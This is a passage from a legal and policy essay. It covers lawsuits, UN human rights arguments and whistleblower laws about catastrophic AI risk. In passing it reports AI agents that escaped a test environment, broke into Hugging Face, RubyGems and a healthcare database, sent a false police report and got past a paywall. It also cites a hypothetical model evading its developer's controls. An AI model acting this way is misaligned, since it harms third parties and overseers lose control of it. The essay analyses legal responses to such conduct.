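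If executives' warnings help to win this case, company lawyers could tell other executives to stop giving them, and the public would then know less about what developers fear.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Before the court considers any of this, the nonprofits must show that they have a right to sue. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Swenson reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with threats from the companies' models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to one of Aetna's policies. The cost of preparing a lawsuit does not count, and the companies will probably argue that warning about technology is these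 groups' normal work.

The plaintiffs must then identify which law the companies have broken, because the Unfair Competition Law mostly borrows its standards from other laws. The nonprofits rely at least partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that damages public health or interferes with the use of property, such as a factory poisoning a river. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits point to both past incidents and future harm. Californian courts have applied the doctrine to products before. In 2017 an appeal court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was poisonous. The companies' knowledge mattered in that case, and the AI executives' warnings could be used to show similar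 knowledge here.

Of the five practices, hacking is the easiest to call unlawful, but computer-crime statutes normally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could also argue that it had not "deployed" the agents, because they were in a test. No statute bans superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, so for those the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that the conduct is a nuisance, or that it is unfair because the likely harm outweighs the benefits. The companies would point to medical discoveries, productivity and several hundred million satisfied users.

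Defendants can also argue that California's legislature already chose in SB 53 to require disclosure instead of limiting what companies build. A plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. But a statute does not permit conduct merely by failing to ban it, and SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so this defence is probably weaker than it first appears.

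How hard causation is to prove depends on which harm the court considers. The complaint opens with incidents in which agents entered an Australian healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to see vote counts in Georgia. All of these involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, but SpaceX can ask the plaintiffs to identify any harm its models caused. For a future catastrophe, nobody can know which company's model would be responsible, and each defendant could argue that a competitor would build the same thing if it stopped. That argument is weaker when the five leading American developers are all defendants in the same case.

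The plaintiffs do not necessarily have to wait for harm to occur. The statute allows a court to stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and the companies have openly proposed to build much more powerful AI. But judges usually want evidence that a threatened harm is likely, which brings back the dispute among experts that consumer law seemed to avoid. The plaintiffs can reply that even a small chance of killing everyone deserves attention, but courts have no settled method for weighing such a risk.

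### Could a judge order a halt?

Even a complete victory on these points might not produce the order the nonprofits want. Judges usually fit an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. If that wrong is a series of break-ins by escaped agents, a judge could order the companies to build stronger test environments, report incidents faster and pay for independent inspections, but still let them train more capable models. To get that training halted, the plaintiffs would have to show that no lesser measure could work. The order they seek therefore depends on their claim that there is no reliable way to control these systems.

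Californian judges can also decline to decide a case under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to act as a regulator or settle complicated economic policy. A defence lawyer would have a very strong argument that freezing the most valuable part of the American technology industry would do so. The judge would also need a way to measure capability, and models do not improve evenly. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at poetry. Somebody would have to test it, and the court might need its own experts for years.

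The companies may also raise free speech, arguing that writing software and publishing its output are forms of expression. They would certainly point out that an order against five companies would not bind a Chinese laboratory or the next American start-up, and that every year of a halt would let these competitors catch up.

The lawsuit might still reveal more than SB 53's summaries do. If it survives the first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled by 13 November. Meta declined to comment, and Claims Journal reports that the other companies did not immediately reply.

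### Florida and eight other states

Attorneys general are in a stronger position because they do not have to show that they lost money. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Uthmeier needed only ordinary facts to bring the case within that law, such as that OpenAI markets ChatGPT and distributes it to consumers throughout the state. The suit makes ten claims, including unfair, unconscionable and deceptive acts as well as negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

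EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports Florida's complaint that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. A jury can understand these injuries to particular people without any theory of misalignment, and at first the case had little to do with losing control of AI.

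OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, relying on the complaint's references to a federal law on children's privacy, while Florida replied that it was suing only under state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, but it helped Florida because state courts are more familiar with state consumer law.

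In September Uthmeier broadened the case and asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the agents' attacks on Hugging Face and on the coding service RubyGems among the evidence. Uthmeier's lawyers also cited Altman's public support for a slowdown, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". In the same motion, they asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from speaking in the first person.

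OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The company had already announced a pause in training its most capable models, so Florida's motion did not cause the pause. The court had not ruled on the motion by mid-November.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of them have Republican attorneys general and that a similar strategy had won $942 million from Meta. The states' main complaint is that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the suits also cite the escaped agents. Claims Journal reports that the states want financial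 penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

The last demand, which is unusual in a consumer lawsuit, would require OpenAI to solve the alignment problem, or at least convince a judge that it had, before letting AI improve itself. Most of the officials making this demand are Republicans, although a Republican president has declined to regulate the industry. Child safety gave them a reason to sue that was unrelated to human extinction, and they then added one of the central demands of people who fear AI could cause it.

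The states could easily give up the same demand in a settlement. OpenAI could offer money and better parental controls, the states could announce a victory for families, and no judge would ever consider self-improving AI. A state that sues mainly over harm to teenagers would have good reason to accept such an offer.

Consumers' interests can also weigh against slowing AI development, since some subscribers want the best model for their monthly fee. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust case, brought in September, in which the plaintiffs argue that the companies harmed paying subscribers by coordinating a slowdown. A court-ordered halt has the advantage that competitors would not have to agree on it among themselves.

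### The AI LEAD Act and bans on false statements

Product-liability law holds a manufacturer responsible when a defective product injures someone, but American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In September 2025, the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over unsafe design, missing warnings or broken promises about safety, but Congress has not passed it.

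The bill would give developers a financial reason to prevent ordinary accidents, and some of the same precautions would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But misalignment fits badly into the law of defective design. In many states, the injured person has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. In a lawsuit over a car's petrol tank, a lawyer can point to a safer tank. If no known method reliably prevents misalignment, there is no safer AI model to point to, except perhaps a less capable one. The lack of such a method makes the danger more serious, and the nonprofits in San Francisco treat it as a reason to stop development, but it may help the developer in court.

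A narrower approach is to punish companies for making false statements about the danger. SB 53 does this, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A regulator could act against a company that falsely claimed to have tested a model for deception, but a ban on false statements does not require companies to find out how dangerous their models are.

### When nobody is left to compensate

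Consumer law usually makes businesses careful through compensation, since a company that expects to pay for injuries will spend money to prevent them. This stops working when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion believes its next model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, eight billion deaths amount to about $100,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of them to about $100 trillion. But the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the threat of lawsuits could add at most $1 billion to its expected costs. Even that is too high, because after extinction there would be no plaintiffs, courts or shareholders.

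Even when a company could not pay for the damage it might cause, insurance normally discourages dangerous behaviour because insurers charge more for it. The nonprofits quote a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer has little reason to charge for losses above its policy limit.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award large punitive damages for near misses. If a small accident showed that a model could have caused a much larger one, the company would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. It would then pay before a catastrophe that might leave nobody to collect the money. But American courts usually keep punitive damages below ten times the compensation, and compensation for an escape like the one that hit Hugging Face would be small. Weil's proposal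 would therefore need a change in the law, and it would work only if a smaller accident came before the catastrophe.

An injunction avoids the problem of compensation because it comes before the harm, but warnings and refunds do not solve that problem. A customer who reads on the packaging that a model might escape human control can decide not to buy it, but will be in the same danger as everyone else if other people buy it.

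## Catastrophic AI risk as a human rights question at the United Nations

Human rights law protects people whether or not they are customers. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would struggle to sue OpenAI as a consumer, but has the same right to life as its subscribers. That right is the basis for arguing that governments already have a legal duty to protect everyone from an AI catastrophe. United Nations bodies have developed most of the law behind this argument, but until 2026 their texts on AI were mostly about discrimination, privacy and development.

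### The right-to-life argument

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, gives every human being an "inherent right to life". The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts who monitor the treaty, set out what this requires in its General Comment 36 of 2018. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. States must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies.
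2. An AI catastrophe is a reasonably foreseeable threat to life, and private companies are building the technology that could cause it.
3. Governments could reduce the threat without taking on a disproportionate burden.
4. Governments therefore have a duty to do so.

The first step follows the Committee's wording closely. General comments are not binding, but courts often rely on them. The Committee calls the duty one of due diligence, so a government must make a proper effort but does not have to succeed. A government that ignores a foreseeable threat may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. The duty therefore applies before any harm occurs, when SB 53 would require few incident reports. The Committee has also applied Article 6 to mass death: it considers the use of nuclear weapons incompatible with the right to life because they can destroy human life "on a catastrophic scale".

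The third step determines how strong a measure the argument can justify. Requiring companies to report incidents and give independent testers access places little burden on a government, while halting AI development would be far more burdensome and much harder to justify under this step.

### Is an AI catastrophe foreseeable?

A threat does not have to reach a fixed probability to count as "reasonably foreseeable". The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar right to life in 46 countries. In 1991 experts warned Turkish officials that methane at an Istanbul rubbish tip might explode. Two years later it did, killing 39 people who lived nearby. The court held Turkey responsible because officials had known about the danger and done too little. In 2025 the court ruled against Italy over toxic dumping near Naples, although nobody could prove exactly how the pollution had affected each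 resident.

Governments can hardly claim to be unaware of AI's risks either. At the launch of the July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed, warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking".

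Knowing that a severe loss of control might happen is different from knowing how likely it is. The Panel's second publication, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate the probability or timing of such a loss, whereas everyone agreed that methane explodes. People who sue governments over climate change have much better evidence because they can cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. The International Court of Justice relied on the IPCC in July 2025, when it advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate.

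Timing is another difficulty. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee considered a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders whose homes were threatened by rising seas. It found that Australia had violated their rights to home life and culture, but a majority rejected the right-to-life claim, partly because Australia still had 10 to 15 years to protect them. Some AI companies expect superintelligence sooner than that, which would make the threat more immediate, but a government could still answer that it had time to act. That answer is weaker for AI than for sea walls, because the Panel warns that by the time governments have the evidence they need, "it might be too late" to use it.

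A claimant would probably do best to start with harms that have nearly happened. Since the summer of 2026, any government has been able to foresee that an escaped AI agent might disable a hospital. A judge could order protection against that danger without ruling on the risk of human extinction.

### Jurisdiction, victims and future people

Climate claimants have often failed because they sued the wrong government. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that the other 32 were not responsible for the claimants' rights merely because their emissions affected Portugal. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a broader view in 2021, accepting that a country could be responsible for the effects of its emissions on children abroad. It still dismissed the case before it because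 the children had not gone to national courts first. General Comment 36 is closer to the 2021 decision. It directs states to regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" effect on the right to life of people elsewhere.

Rights claims over AI are easier than those over climate change in one respect, because there are far fewer possible defendants. According to the Panel, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. But these are also two of the hardest countries to bring claims against. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not let individuals complain to the Committee, and it has long denied that the treaty applies to people outside its territory. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

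The Netherlands does accept complaints, and it is home to ASML, which the Panel lists as a single supplier dominating a stage of advanced chip production. But a complaint about ASML's sales seems unlikely to succeed, because the claimant would have to show that selling a machine to a chip factory has a "direct" effect on lives in another country.

Claimants must usually also show that they are victims. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, in a case brought by an association of older women and four of its members. The association won, but the four women lost their own claims because they had not shown that climate change affected them seriously enough as individuals. This would be even harder to show for an AI catastrophe that endangered everyone equally, because nobody could claim to be specially affected. One way around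 this is to let associations sue, as the court did in the Swiss case.

Future people raise a different problem. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2021 that people not yet born had no individual rights to enforce, but that young claimants could object to a climate law that left most of the burden until later in their lives. If an AI catastrophe came within a few decades, most of its victims would be people already alive today, so the German approach would cover them. It would not cover all the generations who would otherwise have lived, whose loss some people consider even greater. Unlike the future victims of climate change, those generations would never exist, and it is hard to see how someone who never exists could have a right to life.

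### What UN bodies have written about AI

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first general resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. It asked countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. A lawyer could argue that this includes a system nobody can control. But the resolution is mainly about development, inequality, discrimination and privacy, and the closest it comes to misalignment is a mention of "accidents".

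That September, governments agreed the Global Digital Compact, which promises "human oversight of technology" and led to the Panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which opens by warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but does not mention AI in that passage or connect the warning to the Compact's chapter on AI.

The Human Rights Council, made up of 47 governments, has dealt only with more familiar abuses. Its 2023 resolution on new digital technologies covers issues such as discrimination, surveillance and privacy, but not loss of control over AI.

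Human survival has come up more often in the Security Council. At its first AI debate, in July 2023, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng warned of human extinction. In September 2025 Guterres, speaking about the use of force, told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", according to Eastern Mirror's *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI* (2025). In the Council, "human control" generally means that a person decides whether to fire a weapon, which would not help if a model escaped from a company's laboratory.

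The Panel is the main exception to this pattern. Its July report discusses loss of control in its chapters on AI agents and security. The human rights chapters cover privacy, discrimination, political manipulation and children. In a passage on elections, the Panel cites Articles 17, 18, 19 and 25 of the Covenant, which protect privacy, thought, expression and political participation. The report never connects loss of control to the right to life in Article 6. The Panel's founding resolution also bars it from considering military AI.

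The Panel's co-chairs were blunter than the report. In a Panel press release (2026), Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "on its own", and the journalist Maria Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high.

In September the Panel published its first shorter brief, on the Hugging Face attack. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Like the European code's definition, this includes reversible losses of control. The Panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Using the language of security rather than rights, it suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter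 of "collective security", the UN's term for a joint response to threats to peace.

The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, also kept the two subjects apart. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the sessions on safe AI and on human rights for the same three hours of the second day. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the meeting's recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation, and does not include loss of control. L'Orient Today reports that Guterres did raise the long-term future, saying that this might be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines coexist.

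| UN text or event | Loss of control | Human survival |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | No | No |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Only as "human oversight" | Only in the pact it belongs to, without reference to AI |
| Human Rights Council resolution, 2023 | No | No |
| Security Council debates, 2023–2026 | Mostly control over weapons | Yes, in some speeches |
| Panel's report and brief, 2026 | Yes, in detail | "Catastrophic" harm in the report; "our species" in a co-chair's remark |
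| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Not among the recurring themes | Hinted at by Guterres |

### Guterres's call for a global framework

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

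People worried about losing control of AI usually ask for these measures, although Guterres did not present them as protecting the right to life. UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reports, however, that he told the Bletchley summit that oversight of AI should rest on the UN Charter and human rights. In Barbados, the clearest reference to loss of control came from the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, who said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's formal text is titled "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", but Xinhua reports that it urges governments and investors to build AI capacity in poorer countries.

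The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports his demand that AI companies face the same accountability as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology.

The deadline looks very optimistic. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would be an obvious place to negotiate, but GDN Online reports that the first was "not intended to forge a treaty". The American government has preferred self-regulation, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives signed an agreement along those lines with Donald Trump in September. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the plan.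 The plan is a request from an official who cannot compel governments, and it has so far produced no mandate, budget or duty.

### Why human rights bodies have been cautious

Human rights bodies mostly rely on accounts from people who have already suffered. An investigator interviews a prisoner about torture, or a committee hears from a family whose home the police searched illegally. The UN human rights office can document a welfare system that wrongly cuts off disabled people, name those responsible and ask for compensation, but it cannot interview victims of an AI catastrophe that has not happened.

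Rights groups also fear that distant dangers will take attention away from current abuses. In its description of a July 2026 session, published as ITU's *How can we articulate Global AI Governance with Human Rights* (2026), Data Privacy Brasil complained that digital harms, inclusion and human rights "have featured less" in global discussions of AI. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions wanted governments to look beyond technical safety to social harms, and asked for more money for the UN human rights office.

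The coalitions also listed AI uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and lethal targeting without meaningful human control. They called the list illustrative, but unlike the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the General Assembly ten months earlier, it omits AI that copies itself or resists shutdown.

The fear of displacement has some basis. In its July report, the Panel listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of regulation as subjects for future briefs, but the first brief it published was about loss of control. A dramatic incident had evidently given that subject priority. The Dialogue is evidence against displacement, since its recurring themes were the ones rights groups wanted and did not include loss of control. At the UN, at least, catastrophic risk has been neglected more often than the subjects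 rights groups raise.

The lack of present victims is a weaker reason for caution than it seems. The coalitions argue that accountability after harm is "insufficient", and they want a precautionary approach to be the baseline for AI development. Their list also includes systems that would meaningfully help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which is a danger even if no one has died yet. Rights officials have also sometimes proposed drastic remedies. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN high commissioner for human rights, called for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threatened human rights until adequate safeguards existed. Her reasoning would apply just as well to a model that its developer could not control.

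Some tools would serve both human rights and the prevention of catastrophic risk. In July 2026 the UN human rights office's technology project and the consultancy BSR began work on building human rights checks into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). A company that has to test for discrimination before release could also test for deception, if told to. But the two tests need different experts, and a company could pass the discrimination test while ignoring deception.

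### Universal duties without technical thresholds

Of the official terms, the right to life best preserves one part of the original concern, that everyone could be harmed. National security protects a country, and consumer law mainly protects buyers. Human rights belong to people in every country, including the 118 that, according to UN figures cited by the Panel, have no part in major discussions of AI governance. Those countries can claim protection as a right rather than a favour from Washington or Beijing. Guterres came close to this argument when he opened the Dialogue, describing AI as an experiment on "our own societies", carried out "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

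Enforcement is much weaker. The Human Rights Committee can find that a government has violated the Covenant, but it cannot fine anyone, inspect a data centre or order a model shut down. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. National courts have real power over their own governments, and the climate cases show that they will sometimes use it.

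Those cases also show that AI lacks an agreed standard for courts to apply. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Climate scientists had concluded that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent, and the court chose the bottom of that range. A judge who accepted every step of the argument about AI would still need to know which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. The governments that promised at Seoul to work on such thresholds have not agreed on any.

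## Whistleblower protection for staff who report catastrophic risk

A legislature can protect people who warn of a catastrophic risk without agreeing that the risk is real. When an AI company fires someone who raised an alarm, a judge has to decide whether the employee had good reason to believe the warning and whether the company fired them for giving it, but not whether AI could kill everyone. Legislators who disagree about the risk of extinction can therefore support the same bill, and officials may hear about dangers that a developer would prefer to keep private.

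### From the "Right to Warn" letter to draft laws

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction, and Californian legislative staff borrowed their wording to explain SB 1047. But the signatories asked for procedures rather than limits on AI. They wanted companies to drop agreements that banned criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. Companies would also tolerate open criticism and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

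Existing law gave the signatories little help. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signatories feared were not illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

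In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, about OpenAI's employment and severance agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward for reporting. OpenAI replied that its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already dropped its non-disparagement terms. The complaint fitted an SEC rule that bans companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, but that rule would do little for an employee whose warning had nothing to do with securities.

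SB 1047 included protection against retaliation, as Broad-Cavanagh notes in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, but the governor vetoed the bill. Scott Wiener's next bill began with these protections. The March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" (CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster). Wiener added most of the duties on developers later.

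### SB 53's tests for employees

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text that the California Legislature enacted, a frontier developer may not punish an employee for a report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one, if four conditions hold:

1. The employee is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which makes them a "covered employee".
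2. They have "reasonable cause to believe" what the information shows.
3. The information shows either that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on disclosure and safety frameworks, or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of what SB 53 defines as a catastrophic risk.
4. They tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

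Nobody yet knows exactly who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the term could include anyone working on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. The definition clearly excludes most contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. The law also applies only above a computing threshold, and in January 2026 the institute counted just two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Staff at Google DeepMind, where some of the Right to Warn signatories had worked, might therefore have had no protection under the law then.

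*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible, but "illusion" is too strong because an older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 made it illegal for a developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or to hide a reportable incident, and for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework. The older law therefore protects an accountant who reports one of these violations, even if the accountant is not a covered employee under SB 53 and cannot show that anyone might die.

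A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and show reports and responses to its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those the report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The institute notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company worked out who they were and fired them.

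An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Placing this burden on the company can decide a case, because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI denies any connection, and it would be very hard for an outsider to prove one.

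A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, taking into account whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees. State fines are much weaker, capped at $10,000 per violation, which is at most 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, has no death threshold. It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting any of the following:

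- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, regardless of their job or the size of the model. They could take a warning to any member of Congress, as well as to regulators, law enforcement or their managers. Someone alleging retaliation would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If they won, they would get their job back, twice their lost pay, and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

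Congress has not passed the bill, which was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Twenty-two groups had written in its favour, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In October, Trahan and two colleagues proposed protecting whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). That bill could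 protect an employee whose company had lied to customers about safety.

Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the AI proposals but object that it helps employees only after they have reported a risk. A company could still make every employee sign a secrecy agreement that no court would enforce. Congress's audit office found in March that such agreements discourage reports anyway, because staff do not know they are unenforceable. The SEC can fine a company merely for imposing one. SB 53 already goes further than the federal bill on this point, since it forbids developers to enter into such contracts with covered employees.

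Private AI companies can also put pressure on staff through their shares, which staff often need the company's permission to sell. The federal bill is not clear on whether taking back shares counts as retaliation, and Sayidali and colleagues want a sentence added to settle this. In its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises AI company staff, also proposes protecting people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

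### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union protects AI whistleblowers through a general law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019. The AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an anonymous online channel for reports to the AI Office.

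The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, former staff and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's omission of relatives could discourage reports in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

A report under the directive must concern a breach of EU law, which includes potential breaches and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive applies to it. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, ignoring a dangerous test result may be a breach. In many American states, the same conduct would be legal and a report about it would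 not be protected.

The directive also protects some public warnings, which SB 53 and Grassley's bill do not. A whistleblower may go public if officials fail to act in time, or if the whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive's examples of such a danger include "a risk of irreversible damage", which closely resembles the third element of the original concern.

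Each member state writes its own law to apply the directive, so procedures and penalties vary. Some laws cover more than the directive requires. Ireland's, for example, also covers reports of likely danger to any individual's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule.

### Three employees

Suppose a large AI developer fires three employees after each reports a concern to the government. Maya discovered that the company had left alarming results from a deception test out of its published risk summary. Tom reported that a model had evaded the developer's controls inside the company, although nobody was hurt. Ruth wrote only that the enterprise might end in human extinction. For the European column, suppose they work in an EU country whose law goes no further than the directive.

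| | Californian law, including SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya: concealed test result | Yes, whatever her job | Yes, if she reasonably believed that the company had broken federal law or ignored a specific danger | Yes, if she reasonably believed that it breached the AI Act |
| Tom: model evaded controls | Yes, if he is a covered employee and had reason to foresee a catastrophe | Probably, if he reasonably believed that the company had responded badly | Probably, as a potential breach of the duty to manage systemic risk |
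| Ruth: general warning of extinction | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

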